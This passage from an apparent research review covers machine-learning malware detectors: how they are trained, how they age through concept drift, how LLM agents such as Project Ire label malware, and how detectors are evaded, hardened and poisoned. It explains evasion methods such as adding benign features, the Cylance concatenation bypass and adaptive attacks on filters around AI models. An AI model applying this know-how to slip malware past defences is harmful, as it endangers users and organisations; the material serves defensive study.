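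Automated search might also help defenders, because if both sides use similar tools and find the same flaws, fewer flaws are known only to the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore considered its short-term effect ambiguous.

Malware detection looks more like their example of missile defence, where they doubted that saturation was possible. Each interceptor sometimes misses, and a ship can fire only so many before they interfere with one another. If the defence stops nine in ten incoming missiles, ten missiles produce one hit and a thousand produce a hundred, even though the defender also fires a hundred times as many interceptors. A detector that catches 90% of new malware variants likewise misses one in ten however many there are, and attackers can keep making more. More investment helps the defender here only if it raises the detection rate or makes each variant less profitable.

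### Skill, organisation and what each side values

Slayton defines the offence-defence balance as the benefit of attacking minus its cost, compared with the benefit of defending minus its cost. Slayton doubts that cyberspace as a whole has such a balance, and argues that it has to be worked out for particular opponents with particular goals. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a literature review, reports that scholars seem to lean towards the view that offence has the advantage, but have not reached a consensus.

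On this account, attackers often look stronger because they have simpler goals and face badly managed defenders. A thief may only need to copy some files, whereas the defender has to keep a whole network running and secure. A well-run organisation can check software for common errors before release, scan for flaws and install updates promptly. It also has complete access to its own systems, unlike the attacker. The two sides need much the same skills, so Slayton thinks a state can prepare for attack by practising defence.

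Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli program that sabotaged machines in Iran's uranium enrichment plant. In *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), Slayton puts the likely cost at hundreds of millions of dollars for the attackers and only tens of millions for Iran, so defence had the advantage by Jervis's dollar test. The attackers spent much of their money on intelligence, because most of the engineers' knowledge of how to run the machines was not stored on any computer. The attack set Iran's programme back by less than three months.

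The attack went ahead anyway. Slayton estimates that both sides valued the programme at about $10 billion a year, so cost probably mattered little to either. Jervis's test alone therefore cannot predict whether a determined state will attack.

Brandon Valeriano, who reviewed the work, objected that Stuxnet was probably an outlier. Slayton replied that it deserved study because many states want to cause physical damage through computers, and noted that Russia had since blacked out parts of Ukraine's electricity grid. That justifies studying Stuxnet, but one case cannot show what attacks usually cost, and Slayton calls the figures order-of-magnitude estimates. Stuxnet is also a poor guide to the cost of ordinary crime, because ransomware groups can encrypt whatever files they find without understanding centrifuges. The contrast supports Slayton's wider point that the attacker's goal matters.

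### Where the military analogy fails

Armies have to build every tank and aircraft, but anyone can copy a program at almost no cost. The same exploit can work on thousands of servers, and a single patch can protect them all. Each side spends most of its money producing the first copy, so Jervis's comparison of a dollar of attack with a dollar of defence depends heavily on how many times each side reuses its work.

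Defenders in computing can also change the terrain. Jervis described states that moved their borders to a river or a mountain range because they could not move the river or the mountains. Software developers can close a whole class of attack routes at once by removing a dangerous feature, confining programs in a sandbox or withdrawing an old protocol. This power belongs mainly to the companies that write the software. A school that runs someone else's print server has to defend the software as supplied.

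Richardson's equations describe an arms race between two known rivals, whereas a company faces thousands of attackers who may never have heard of one another. It often cannot tell who they are, so it cannot watch them arm or threaten them with retaliation. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone with an interest in repairing a system as a single defender, which overstates what separate companies achieve if they don't share their findings.

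Fighting also wears armies down. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model, the attacker loses troops wherever it breaks through. A bomber crew with a 4% chance of being lost on each raid had only a 29% chance of surviving the standard tour of 30. A criminal whose computer attack fails can usually try again, which is one reason Chismon thinks AI favours attackers. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one success.

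Computer attackers who rely on an unknown flaw do have something to lose, though, because using it may reveal it to defenders, who can then repair it everywhere. A state may therefore save such a flaw for an important target, as the British held back Window until they thought the raids justified revealing it.

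## How machine-learning malware detectors work and why they age

Malware loses much of its value to attackers once anti-virus companies have a copy, just as a software flaw does once defenders know about it. A signature scanner uses the copy to recognise that particular piece of malware. A learned detector derives a general rule from millions of malware samples and millions of harmless files, so it can also flag files that nobody has analysed. The rule goes out of date because malware and ordinary software both keep changing.

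### From files to a verdict

The first step is to collect and label files. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) describe a public collection of 3,238,315 files in six formats: 32-bit and 64-bit Windows programs, programs for Microsoft's .NET system, Android apps, Linux programs and PDF documents. Every day from September 2023 to December 2024, they listed the files uploaded to VirusTotal for the first time. They discarded near-duplicates, so that one widely copied virus could not dominate, and kept equal numbers of malicious and harmless files.

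Nobody can inspect three million files by hand, so the researchers took their labels from the roughly 70 anti-virus products on VirusTotal. They looked up the verdicts again at least 90 days after a file first appeared, which gave the products time to catch up with new malware. A file counted as malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it and as harmless if none did. Discarding the files in between made the rest easier to classify than the files a detector meets in use, and any malware that every product still missed was labelled harmless.

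The next step is to turn each file into a list of numbers, called features. For each Windows program, Joyce and colleagues used 2,568 features, including the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, the header entries that tell Windows how to load the program, whether certain text strings appear, and details of any code-signing certificate. Drebin, an Android detector, instead records which permissions an app requests and which system functions it calls.

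Training then fits a rule to the labelled examples. Drebin's rule is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the app has feature $i$ and 0 otherwise. A feature that is common in malware and rare in harmless apps usually gets a positive weight $w_i$. Joyce and colleagues used decision trees, which sort files through a series of yes-or-no tests. They built 500 trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors the earlier ones left.

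Finally, a detector needs a threshold above which a score raises an alarm. Joyce and colleagues trained a detector on the first 52 weeks of files and tested it on the next 12. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless files, it caught 94.48% of the malicious ones. At the share of malware that Bridges and colleagues assumed in their cost model, though, only about half of the alarms would be correct. Joyce and colleagues note that many uses need a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

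The advantage of learned detectors over signatures is in detecting new malware. In the Oak Ridge test, they caught far more of it than the signature products did.

### Files that every product missed

Joyce and colleagues also assembled a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal flagged when they first appeared, but that at least five products each flagged later. They tested their detector on these files mixed with the same 303,000 harmless files as before.

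They did not report a detection rate for the challenge set of evasive files, but they gave two summary measures. One is the chance that the detector scores a random malicious file higher than a random harmless one, which fell from 0.9969 on the ordinary test set to 0.9542 on the challenge set. The detector therefore ranked about 3 pairs in 1,000 wrongly on the ordinary set and 46 in 1,000 on the challenge set, roughly 15 times as many.

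The other measure, the share of alarms that are correct averaged over all possible thresholds, fell from 0.9971 to 0.5722. Part of this drop occurred because malicious files made up half of the ordinary test but only 2% of the challenge test, so a detector that guessed at random would have scored about 0.5 on the first and 0.02 on the second. The 15-fold rise in ranking errors is the fairer comparison, and it is still large.

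The detector coped better with unfamiliar malware families than with files that had already evaded other detectors. The ordinary test set contained 2,709 files from 75 malware families that did not appear in the training data. When these were mixed with the harmless files, the detector scored 0.8992 on the second measure, although malicious files were even rarer in this mixture than in the challenge test.

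### Why a random split flatters a detector

Researchers call the change in what harmful and harmless inputs look like concept drift. Joyce and colleagues saw little of it over 12 weeks, but over longer periods it can be severe. Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, cite an Android detector that Chen and colleagues trained on one year of apps. Its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of alarms that are right, with the detection rate $R$:

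$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that many published tests hid this decline. Researchers usually shuffled all the files, trained a detector on some and tested it on the rest. If a new family appeared in 2017, a random split would put some of its members in the training set and others in the test set. The detector would then get credit for recognising relatives of malware it had already been trained on, which no real detector could have done on the day the family appeared.

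*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the same study, measured the effect on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. Drebin's F1 was 0.85 with random splits, but 0.47 when it was trained on the apps from 2014 and tested on those from the following four years. A deep-learning detector that used the same features fell from 0.84 to 0.36.

They set three conditions for a fair test:

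1. Every training file must be older than every test file.
2. The malicious and harmless files in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones.
3. The test set must contain a realistic share of malware, which they put at about 10% for Android.

The third condition matters because F1 depends on the share of apps that are malicious. A detector that catches 70% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps has an F1 of 0.65 if a tenth of the apps are malicious and 0.82 if nine-tenths are.

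To compare detectors as they age, Pendlebury and colleagues divided the test period into $N$ slots, usually months, and measured the area under the performance curve:

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f(k+1)+f(k)}{2}$$

Here $f(k)$ is the F1 score, or any other measure, in slot $k$. A detector that scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in three successive months has an area under time of $(0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6$. A perfect detector that never aged would have an area of 1. Over the four years of the later study, Drebin had 0.50 and the deep-learning detector 0.49. The 2018 study suggested that deep learning aged better, but Kan and colleagues found, with more years of data, that it was ahead for only part of the period.

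The decline was also uneven. Drebin's area under time was 0.75 in the first three months, 0.31 at the start of the third year, 0.55 late in the fourth and 0.14 in the final three months. A single average is therefore a poor guide to how a detector will do next month.

Most of the loss came from missed malware. Over the first two years, Drebin's precision averaged 0.85 but its detection rate averaged only 0.49. Kan and colleagues raised the detection rate to 0.91 by training on a mixture that was 95% malware, but false alarms rose from 596 to 13,978. Choosing the mixture that gave the best F1 raised the two-year F1 only from 0.61 to 0.64, so adjusting the mixture did not make up for stale training data.

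### How much of the ageing attackers cause

Some drift has nothing to do with attackers. Phone makers release new versions of Android, and honest developers start using new functions. Drebin raised 596 false alarms in its first two years of testing and 2,605 in the next two. The later period may have contained more apps, but precision fell as well, and the developers of harmless apps were presumably not trying to make them look malicious.

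Attackers cause drift in two ways. They test malware against scanners before releasing it, which *Trident* (2026) gives as one reason why trained detectors get worse. Even without testing, they drop malware that detectors catch, because it earns little, and keep using malware that slips through. After a year, the malware in circulation is disproportionately the kind that last year's detectors miss.

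It is hard to say how much of the decline attackers caused, because Kan and colleagues measured the total and did not separate its causes. The challenge set allows a cleaner comparison. Its files came from all 64 weeks of collection, 52 of which overlapped with the training data, so their age can't explain why the detector did so much worse on them. Some may be unusual programs, but getting past about 70 products at once is what one would expect of malware that its author had tested first.

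Malware detectors age partly because attackers change their malware to evade them. A program that reads handwritten postcodes also gets worse as handwriting changes, but nobody changes their handwriting to stop the program reading it. *REPLICANT* (2026) finds that retraining on newer files recovers accuracy on ordinary new malware but barely reduces the success of deliberate evasion.

### What retraining costs

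The obvious remedy is to keep retraining the detector, and the main difficulty is labelling the new files. According to *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), an expert must take new malware apart or it must be run for a long time in a sandbox, and neither method works at scale. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to label fewer files.

In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026), Minnei, Manca and colleagues tested this on 1.5 million Windows files from two older EMBER collections. They trained a detector on the first month's files and updated it every month, with true labels for only some of the new files. In one version they picked these files at random, and in another they used BADGE, which picks files that the detector is unsure about and that differ from one another. The table gives the average detection rate at a 1% false-positive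 rate.

| Share of new files labelled | Picked at random | Picked by BADGE |
|---|---|---|
| None (never retrained) | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| 1% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| 2% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| 5% | 75.1% | 79.6% |
| 10% | 79.0% | 84.8% |
| All | 86.7% | 86.7% |

Even 1% of the labels, picked at random, recovered a third of the loss, and a well-chosen 10% recovered nearly all of it. The gains were smaller on Android apps because the detector had lost less without retraining.

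The Windows collections come to very roughly 60,000 files a month, so a 10% budget still means labelling 6,000. If each took an analyst an hour, the job would occupy nearly 40 people. The experiment also had its labels immediately, because they came with the data. Joyce and colleagues waited weeks for reliable verdicts, and a company that did the same would always be retraining on slightly old malware.

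Letting the detector label files itself takes almost no effort, but it made detection worse. When Minnei and colleagues added the detector's most confident verdicts to the training data as if they were true, the Windows detection rate fell to about 52%, compared with 56.6% for the detector they left unchanged. With more of these labels, it fell to 48%, because the detector was training on its own mistakes and making more of them. Its verdicts helped only when combined with some real labels, and mainly when those covered less than 2% of the files.

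One could also retrain less often. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared three policies on 23,190 malicious Android apps, sorted by date and divided into batches of 50: never retraining, retraining on every batch, and retraining only when the apps seemed to have changed. The paper's best method for detecting a change needs no labels. It draws a boundary around most of the apps in one batch and counts how many in the next fall outside it.

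The study's best classifier was 82.5% accurate with no retraining, 96.7% with retraining on every batch, and 94.9% with retraining only when a change was detected. The last policy needed about 65% fewer training runs than retraining on every batch. Each run used labelled apps from the current batch only, so this policy would also reduce labelling by a similar share.

These figures are probably too favourable. The classifiers had to distinguish malware families from one another, which is a different task from telling malware from harmless apps. The researchers also tuned each classifier on the same 40 apps they tested it on, because the batches were too small to set aside separate apps for tuning. They call the result an upper bound on performance. The comparison between the three policies is more trustworthy than the accuracy figures, since all three had the same advantage.

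When retraining is late, a detector can at least flag its unreliable verdicts. Alharbi and Syed propose comparing each new file's score with the scores of earlier files whose correct labels are known. If the new score is too unusual, the system refers the file to a human investigator. This limits the harm from ageing, but it adds work for the same experts who are too few to do the labelling.

### Language models as malware analysts

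A learned detector of the kind described so far summarises a file as a list of numbers. A human analyst works out what the code does, which takes far longer. In August 2025 Microsoft announced a prototype called Project Ire, which uses a language model to do the analyst's job. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes the procedure:

1. Standard tools identify the type of file and the parts worth examining.
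2. Other tools reconstruct the order in which the program's pieces can run.
3. The language model goes through the important functions one at a time, calling on decompilers, which turn machine code back into something readable, and on sandboxes.
4. The system records each finding in a log that a person can check.
5. A separate tool compares the claims in the draft report with the log and with statements from human experts.
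6. The system writes a report and labels the file malicious or harmless.

In one test, the system wrongly identified a function as a defence against analysis. The checking tool marked the claim as unsupported, and the developers later corrected the decompiler's rules.

On a public set of Windows drivers, Project Ire had a precision of 0.98 and a detection rate of 0.83. A harder test used nearly 4,000 files that none of Microsoft's automated systems could classify and that were waiting for human experts. All the files were newer than the language models' training data. On this test, precision was 0.89, the detection rate was 0.26 and the false-positive rate was 4%.

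These figures imply that about 2,200 of the hard files, somewhat more than half, were malicious, and that Project Ire found fewer than 600 of them. A detection rate of 26% would be poor for an ordinary detector, but ordinary detectors had already failed on these files, so every correct verdict saved an expert some work. Precision would be much lower in everyday use. If only one file in a hundred were malicious and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 6% of the alarms would be correct.

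Microsoft tested its own product and did not publish the hard files, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. Help Net Security's *Project Ire* reports that, according to Mike Walker, a research manager at the company, the system disagreed with a human expert in several cases and turned out to be right. He did not say how often it disagreed with an expert and was wrong. Language models have improved a great deal since August 2025, and a current one might find more.

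Research on successors is still thin. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey from August, lists only two papers on malware analysis. One describes MAD-AGENT, which combines code analysis, a sandbox run and reports on known threats. The other describes a system for getting malicious Android apps past detectors. *Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent* (2026) applies agents to the related task of identifying the methods an attacker has used. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) tested models on identifying specific signs of malice in Python packages. On average, 70% of the signs they named were correct, but they missed 59% of those present, a pattern similar to Project Ire's.

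That combination might suit labelling better than detection, because a company needs correct labels for only some new files to retrain its detector. But at Project Ire's precision on the hard files, about one in nine of its "malicious" labels would be wrong, and Minnei and colleagues' results show how quickly wrong labels can spoil a detector. An agent's wrong labels may do less harm than the detector's own, because they are less likely to repeat errors the detector already makes.

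## How learned detectors are evaded and hardened

Attackers can evade a learned detector even if its owner keeps retraining it on recent, correctly labelled files. The detector relies on signs that tended to accompany harm in the training examples, such as a permission that malicious apps often request, rather than observing harm directly. If an attacker changes enough of these signs and leaves the harmful part alone, the detector will classify the file as harmless even though it does the same damage.

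Drebin, an Android malware detector, scores an app by adding up the weights of its features. Suppose it gives a malicious app a score of 5 and raises an alarm at anything above 2, and that several features common in ordinary apps each have a weight of −0.8. If the attacker adds four of those features, the score falls to 1.8 and the app passes, though it steals the same data as before. Spammers similarly added innocent words to their messages.

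Training gives weight to any feature that separates the malicious examples from the harmless ones, including features that an attacker can easily add. It does not favour signs that the attacker cannot remove, such as an app reading the contacts it steals.

### Malicious PDFs and a video game

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013, measured how little an attacker has to change to evade a detector. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 structural keywords occurred in a PDF. Deleting part of a PDF can corrupt it, but adding content is easy, so the researchers only allowed the attack to raise the counts. They set each detector's threshold to flag 0.5% of harmless files.

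Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a detector that used a weighted sum, however the researchers tuned it. A keyword has the same weight in every file, so the attack could add the most helpful one up to the limit, then move on to the next.

The researchers also tried an attacker who knew which features the detector used and what type of rule it had, but not its weights or training data. This attacker collected 100 files, submitted them to the detector, trained a substitute on its verdicts and attacked the substitute. The disguises worked on the real detector only slightly less often, so keeping the weights and training data secret gave it little protection.

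Neural networks seemed far harder to evade, but much of this was because the attack got stuck. It moved in whichever direction lowered the detector's score fastest, and for most malicious files the score barely changed in any direction, so the attack stopped. When the researchers changed the attack to also make the file resemble known harmless ones, it succeeded much more often.

In 2019 two researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, found a similar weakness in anti-virus software sold by Cylance, which judged programs with a neural network. The software was strongly biased towards a particular video game. SC Media reports that Cylance had whitelisted some of the game's programs, perhaps to prevent false alarms. The researchers appended text from the game to malicious files, which did not change what the files did. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI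 antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, this got all of the top ten malicious programs of May 2019 past the product, and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

Cylance disputed the researchers' description of the concatenation attack as a universal bypass, and in its own tests the attack succeeded 50% of the time. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an official notice, says the attack would take little effort at either rate. Cylance sent customers a patch three days after the researchers published. The patch added checks for tampering, reduced the influence that any one feature could have, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

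The CERT Coordination Center thought attackers could almost certainly still use the remaining features to evade the detector. It did not expect an easy solution, because the weakness is common to machine learning in general. It advised companies to keep using signatures and hand-written rules as well. Unlike a patch for an ordinary software flaw, Cylance's patch dealt with one example of the weakness without removing the weakness itself.

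### Changing the numbers or changing the program

A researcher can test a detector by changing either a file or the list of numbers that describes it. Changing the numbers is quick, but the result may describe a program that cannot exist. For example, if the researcher sets "reads contacts" to zero for an app that steals contacts, the numbers describe an app that no attacker could build.

*REPLICANT* calls this the inverse mapping problem and lists four requirements for a realistic attack. The attacker must be able to make the change in practice, the program must keep its malicious behaviour, the result must look plausible to a person inspecting it, and the change must survive any cleaning the defender does before analysis. Attacks on Android detectors usually meet these requirements by copying self-contained pieces of code from harmless apps into the malware, which adds features without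 removing any and so leaves the malicious part intact.

An attack's success rate can overstate the danger if the attack alters only the numbers a detector takes as input, because some of its successes correspond to no working program. When the attack modifies real programs, researchers limit it to a fixed list of changes. Criminals may know others, so the success rate can understate the danger.

### Defences that looked strong

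Much of the research on defences has concerned image recognition, where an attacker alters the pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference but the program mislabels the image. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, all of which their developers claimed could withstand an attacker with full access to the neural network.

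The standard attacks use the gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each pixel affects the network's output. They repeatedly shift the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error. Seven of the nine defences worked by making the gradient unreliable. Some used steps that have no gradient, some added randomness that changed the gradient every time, and some passed the image through so many stages that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew too large to use. Images that fooled the network still existed, but the standard attacks could no longer find them.

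Athalye and colleagues found another way to estimate a useful direction in each case, for example by averaging over a defence's random choices. They kept to each defence's own limits, which in several cases allowed each pixel to change by at most 8 levels out of 256. Tested on their own, six of the seven defences classified at most 9% of the attacked images correctly, and the seventh classified 55% correctly.

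The inventors had mostly tested their defences against strong attacks, but had not adapted those attacks to each defence. Šrndić and Laskov had made the same mistake with their PDF detector. Testing a new defence therefore requires a serious attempt to break it, with full knowledge of how it works. Such an attempt can prove that a defence fails but not that it is secure, because a better attack may exist.

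Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs that a defence is only hiding its gradients. One is that a crude attack does better than a sophisticated one. Another is that an attack sometimes fails even when it can change the image without limit, which should always be enough to succeed. Other researchers began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can show none of the five signs and still be weak.

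Filters that companies place around AI models have had similar trouble. Several stopped nearly all known attacks but did badly against attacks designed to evade them.

### Training on attacks

Two of the nine defences did not depend on spoiled gradients. Both used adversarial training, which means retraining a program on attacks that got past it. The better one classified 47% of the attacked images correctly. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove its inventors' claims, but they noted that it gave only limited protection against kinds of change it had not been trained on.

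The usual way to write adversarial training is as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in \Delta(x)} L\big(f_{\phi}(x'),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here $f_\phi$ is the detector and $\phi$ is its adjustable numbers, such as Drebin's weights. Each training example is a file $x$ with its true label $y$, and $\Delta(x)$ is the set of altered versions of the file that the attacker could produce. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the detector's verdict is.

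In the inner problem, the maximum, the attacker looks for the altered version of each file that produces the worst verdict from a fixed detector. In the outer problem, the minimum, the defender chooses the detector's settings to make the average of those worst verdicts as good as possible. Ordinary training leaves out the inner problem and uses the files unaltered.

The two methods can prefer different detectors. Suppose that a malicious file has only two possible disguises and that the defender can choose between two detectors, with these chances of missing the file:

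| Detector | No disguise | Disguise 1 | Disguise 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| B | 8% | 15% | 20% | 20% |

Ordinary training chooses A, and adversarial training chooses B. The price of B is that it misses four times as many undisguised files.

Nobody can check every disguise. One of the feature sets in *REPLICANT* allows 3,143 additions to an app, and there are roughly $10^{28}$ ways to choose ten of them. Defenders therefore run an attack program that finds some disguises that evade the detector, and hope that these resemble the ones it missed. If the attack program searches poorly, the detector learns to resist only weak attacks.

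How often the defender retrains the detector also matters. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on three families of Windows malware and attacked them with a program that tries combinations of changes to the files, favouring those that have worked before. They compared a detector retrained once with one retrained after each new round of attacks until the attacks stopped succeeding. The table gives the share of malicious test files that evaded each detector.

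| Malware family | No adversarial training | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.8% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.4% | 45.3% | 1.9% |
| DCRat | 96.0% | 90.0% | 0% |

For DCRat, one round had almost no effect because the attack program found other disguises. It produced 155 new variants in each of three rounds and then no more. For Strab, the number rose and fell before reaching one in the fifth round.

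The researchers call the final result near-total immunity, which is too strong. They used a single type of detector and only 500 files per family, half of them harmless. Their percentages fit test sets of about 50 malicious files, in which case the 1.9% for Strab would be one file. That file would also account for their finding that evading the hardened Strab detector took 3,118 attempts, up from an average of 31. The attack program also chose from the same list of changes in training and in the final test.

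### Guarantees for a stated set of changes

Athalye and colleagues did not test two defences from the same conference because they came with mathematical proofs. In this approach, called certified robustness, the defender specifies a set of changes and proves that none of them can alter the verdict on a given file. The proof covers every attack within the set, including those nobody has thought of.

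A simple design shows how such a proof can work. The detector divides a file into 100 blocks, judges each block separately and goes with the majority. Suppose that 70 blocks look malicious and 30 look harmless. Each block that the attacker rewrites can switch only one vote, so after 19 rewrites the count is still at least 51 to 49. In general, if $m$ blocks vote "malicious" and $h$ vote "harmless", the verdict is safe against any $r$ rewritten blocks as long as

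$$r < \frac{m-h}{2}$$

The guarantee differs from file to file. A file that starts with a 55 to 45 split is safe against only four rewrites. The guarantee also covers the detector's verdict whether or not it is correct, so a file wrongly classified as harmless may still be certified.

The attacker can also evade the detector without invalidating the proof, because the proof doesn't cover added blocks. Instead of rewriting existing blocks, he can attach 41 new ones that look harmless, which changes the vote to 70 for malicious and 71 for harmless.

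The defender could instead prove a guarantee that covers additions. If a detector counts only evidence of harm, adding material to a file can never lower the file's score. Such a detector would not have been fooled by text from a video game. However, it would ignore signs that a file is harmless, so it would probably raise more false alarms about installers and other legitimate programs that do unusual things. It would also have no guarantee against an attacker who encrypts the suspicious part of a file instead of adding to it.

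Ideally, a defender would certify a malware detector against every change that leaves the malicious behaviour intact. Cohen showed that no program can always decide whether two versions of a virus are equivalent, so nobody can define that set of changes in a usable form. The defender has to use a simpler set, such as rewrites of a limited number of blocks, and attackers have no reason to stay within it.

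### A large test on Android

*REPLICANT*, published in August 2026, tested evasion and adversarial training together on a much larger scale. Its attacker is a program that learns by trial and error to disguise a malicious Android app. At each step, it either copies in a piece of code from a harmless app or submits the result to the detector, which returns only "malicious" or "harmless". It receives a reward for evading detection and a small penalty for every change and every failed submission. It trains against a substitute detector, built from different training data, before attacking the real one.

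The researchers used 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malicious, with seven kinds of detector and three sets of features. They ran 379,680 attack trials, each testing one attack method against one detector set-up, from one random starting point, on many apps. Most trials compared ten attack methods across 1,764 pairings of a substitute detector with a real one. The attacks used only malware that every detector caught before it was disguised, so that the detectors' ordinary mistakes did not count as successful attacks.

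Averaged over all the pairings, the attack got 78.8% of the malicious apps past the detectors within 20 submissions, using 7.4 submissions per app on average. Three earlier attacks succeeded with between 57% and 65% under the same conditions, and a version of the new attack that chose its changes at random succeeded with 59%. Most of the attack's success therefore came from the detectors' weakness, and its method of choosing changes added about 20 percentage points.

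The attack's highest success rate was 96.6%, when the substitute and the real detector were of the same kind and used the same features. When they differed in kind, features and training year, the rate was 73.0%. Reusing the disguised apps that had fooled the substitute worked only 43.3% of the time. The learned method of choosing changes transferred better than the disguised apps themselves, so a company can't stop attackers from using the method by blocking a particular disguised app.

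Evasion was also easier against older detectors. The success rate was 70.0% on malware from the detector's training year, 89.4% on malware from two years later and 95.4% on malware from three years later. Concept drift thus weakens a detector even on malware it still recognises.

The researchers then hardened the detectors with 15 rounds of adversarial training. In each round they trained a new attacker against the current detector and added every successful disguise to the detector's training data. The attacker had full access to the detector, including its confidence scores, because a company testing its own product would have the same access. They tested the hardened detectors against two attackers, the learning program and an older, greedy method that always makes whichever change lowers the score most.

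| Detectors hardened against | Success of the learning attacker | Success of the greedy attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The learning attacker | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| The greedy attacker | 62.4% | 35.6% |

The detectors trained against the learning attacker also resisted the greedy one, which they had not been trained against. Training against the greedy attacker worked much less well, even against that same attacker. The greedy attacker keeps making similar choices, so its disguises cover few of the possibilities, whereas the learning attacker tries many combinations while it learns what works.

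Even after hardening, one of the seven detectors did worse than the average, missing 51.2% of the greedy attacker's disguises. Hardening also lowered the average F1 score on ordinary apps in the first month of use from 0.80 to 0.75, although the hardened detectors did slightly better over three years.

### An attacker with new moves

Those tests gave the attacker the same pieces of code that the defender had trained on. The researchers next trained the detectors on only half of the pieces. When the attacker used that half too, the learning program succeeded 8.7% of the time. The researchers then gave the attacker the other half, a tenth of the total at a time, without retraining the detectors. Once the attacker had all the pieces, the program succeeded 91.3% of the time.

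Adversarial training had made the detectors resistant to particular changes, but little of that resistance carried over to changes they had not been trained on. The defender had minimised the worst case over one set $\Delta(x)$, and the attacker then used a larger one. A certificate also covers only a limited set of changes, but the defender at least knows what that set is. Jurečková and colleagues' near-zero rates probably also hold only within a limited set.

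In practice, a defender cannot list all the code that criminals might copy into an app, and every new harmless app on the market gives criminals more to copy. The defender can keep adding disguises to the training data, but only after seeing them.

The last experiment compared five maintenance plans for keeping detectors both accurate and hard to evade as apps change, following the detectors through 2022, 2023 and 2024. Monthly retraining used correct labels for the 400 new apps each month that the detector classified with the least confidence. Accuracy in the table is the area under time for the F1 score.

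| Maintenance plan | Accuracy over time | Success of an attacker with full access | Success of an attacker who sees only verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly retraining | 0.50 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training at the start | 0.30 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training at the start, then monthly retraining | 0.48 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| The same, with new disguises added every month | 0.49 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

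Ordinary retraining had barely hindered the attackers. Adversarial training stopped them but did little to slow the detector's ageing, and retraining a hardened detector on ordinary new apps undid some of its hardening. The last plan avoided this by running one round of adversarial training every month on the newly collected malware.

Each attacker in this experiment kept the strategy it had learned at the start, while the defender went on learning for three years. A hardened detector let through 0.1% of the disguises from such a fixed attacker, but 9.9% in the earlier test, where the attacker trained against the hardened detector. A defence should be tested against an adaptive attacker, so the 0.6% in the table is weak evidence of how the best plan would fare against criminals who also update their methods. An accuracy of 0.49 is also still poor.

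The study is also limited to one platform, one collection of apps and one kind of change, the copying of harmless code. The researchers worked out in advance how each piece of code would alter the features and calculated the results from that, instead of rebuilding and running every disguised app. Their detectors examine an app without running it, whereas a commercial product may also watch the app's behaviour and check the developer's reputation. The 78.8% therefore shows how fragile this type of detector is, but does not estimate how much malware gets onto phones.

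### Windows variants and mislabelled examples

Defenders need disguised malware to train on, and making it is slow. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, published a ready-made collection in May. They ran five existing attack programs, one of them in two versions, on real Windows malware. They then used a detector trained on the 2018 EMBER collection, a predecessor of the one Joyce and colleagues built, to choose the best variant of each file.

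The detector had flagged 18,750 of the original files in the larger of their two sets, which they sorted by malware family. For 18,441 of these files, or 98.35%, at least one of the programs produced a variant that evaded it. The figure was 92.2% in the other set, sorted by type of malware. Both figures take the best of six attempts, so a single program would have done worse.

The 2018 detector was also an easy target, having missed more than half of the family-sorted files before anyone changed them. The detector trained on EMBER2024 caught 97.6% of the same originals, and the attack programs had little success against it or against most of the ten leading anti-virus products the researchers checked. Disguises the programs had developed against the old detector did not carry over well. The researchers did not check that the altered files still ran, and acknowledge that such attack programs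 sometimes produce broken files.

They also used their collection to study poisoning, in which misleading examples get into a detector's training data. They imagined a company that collects disguised malware and labels it with another detector. If a disguised file fools that detector too, it enters the training data marked as harmless. The researchers retrained their own detector many times, varying how many disguised files they added and how many of these had the wrong label.

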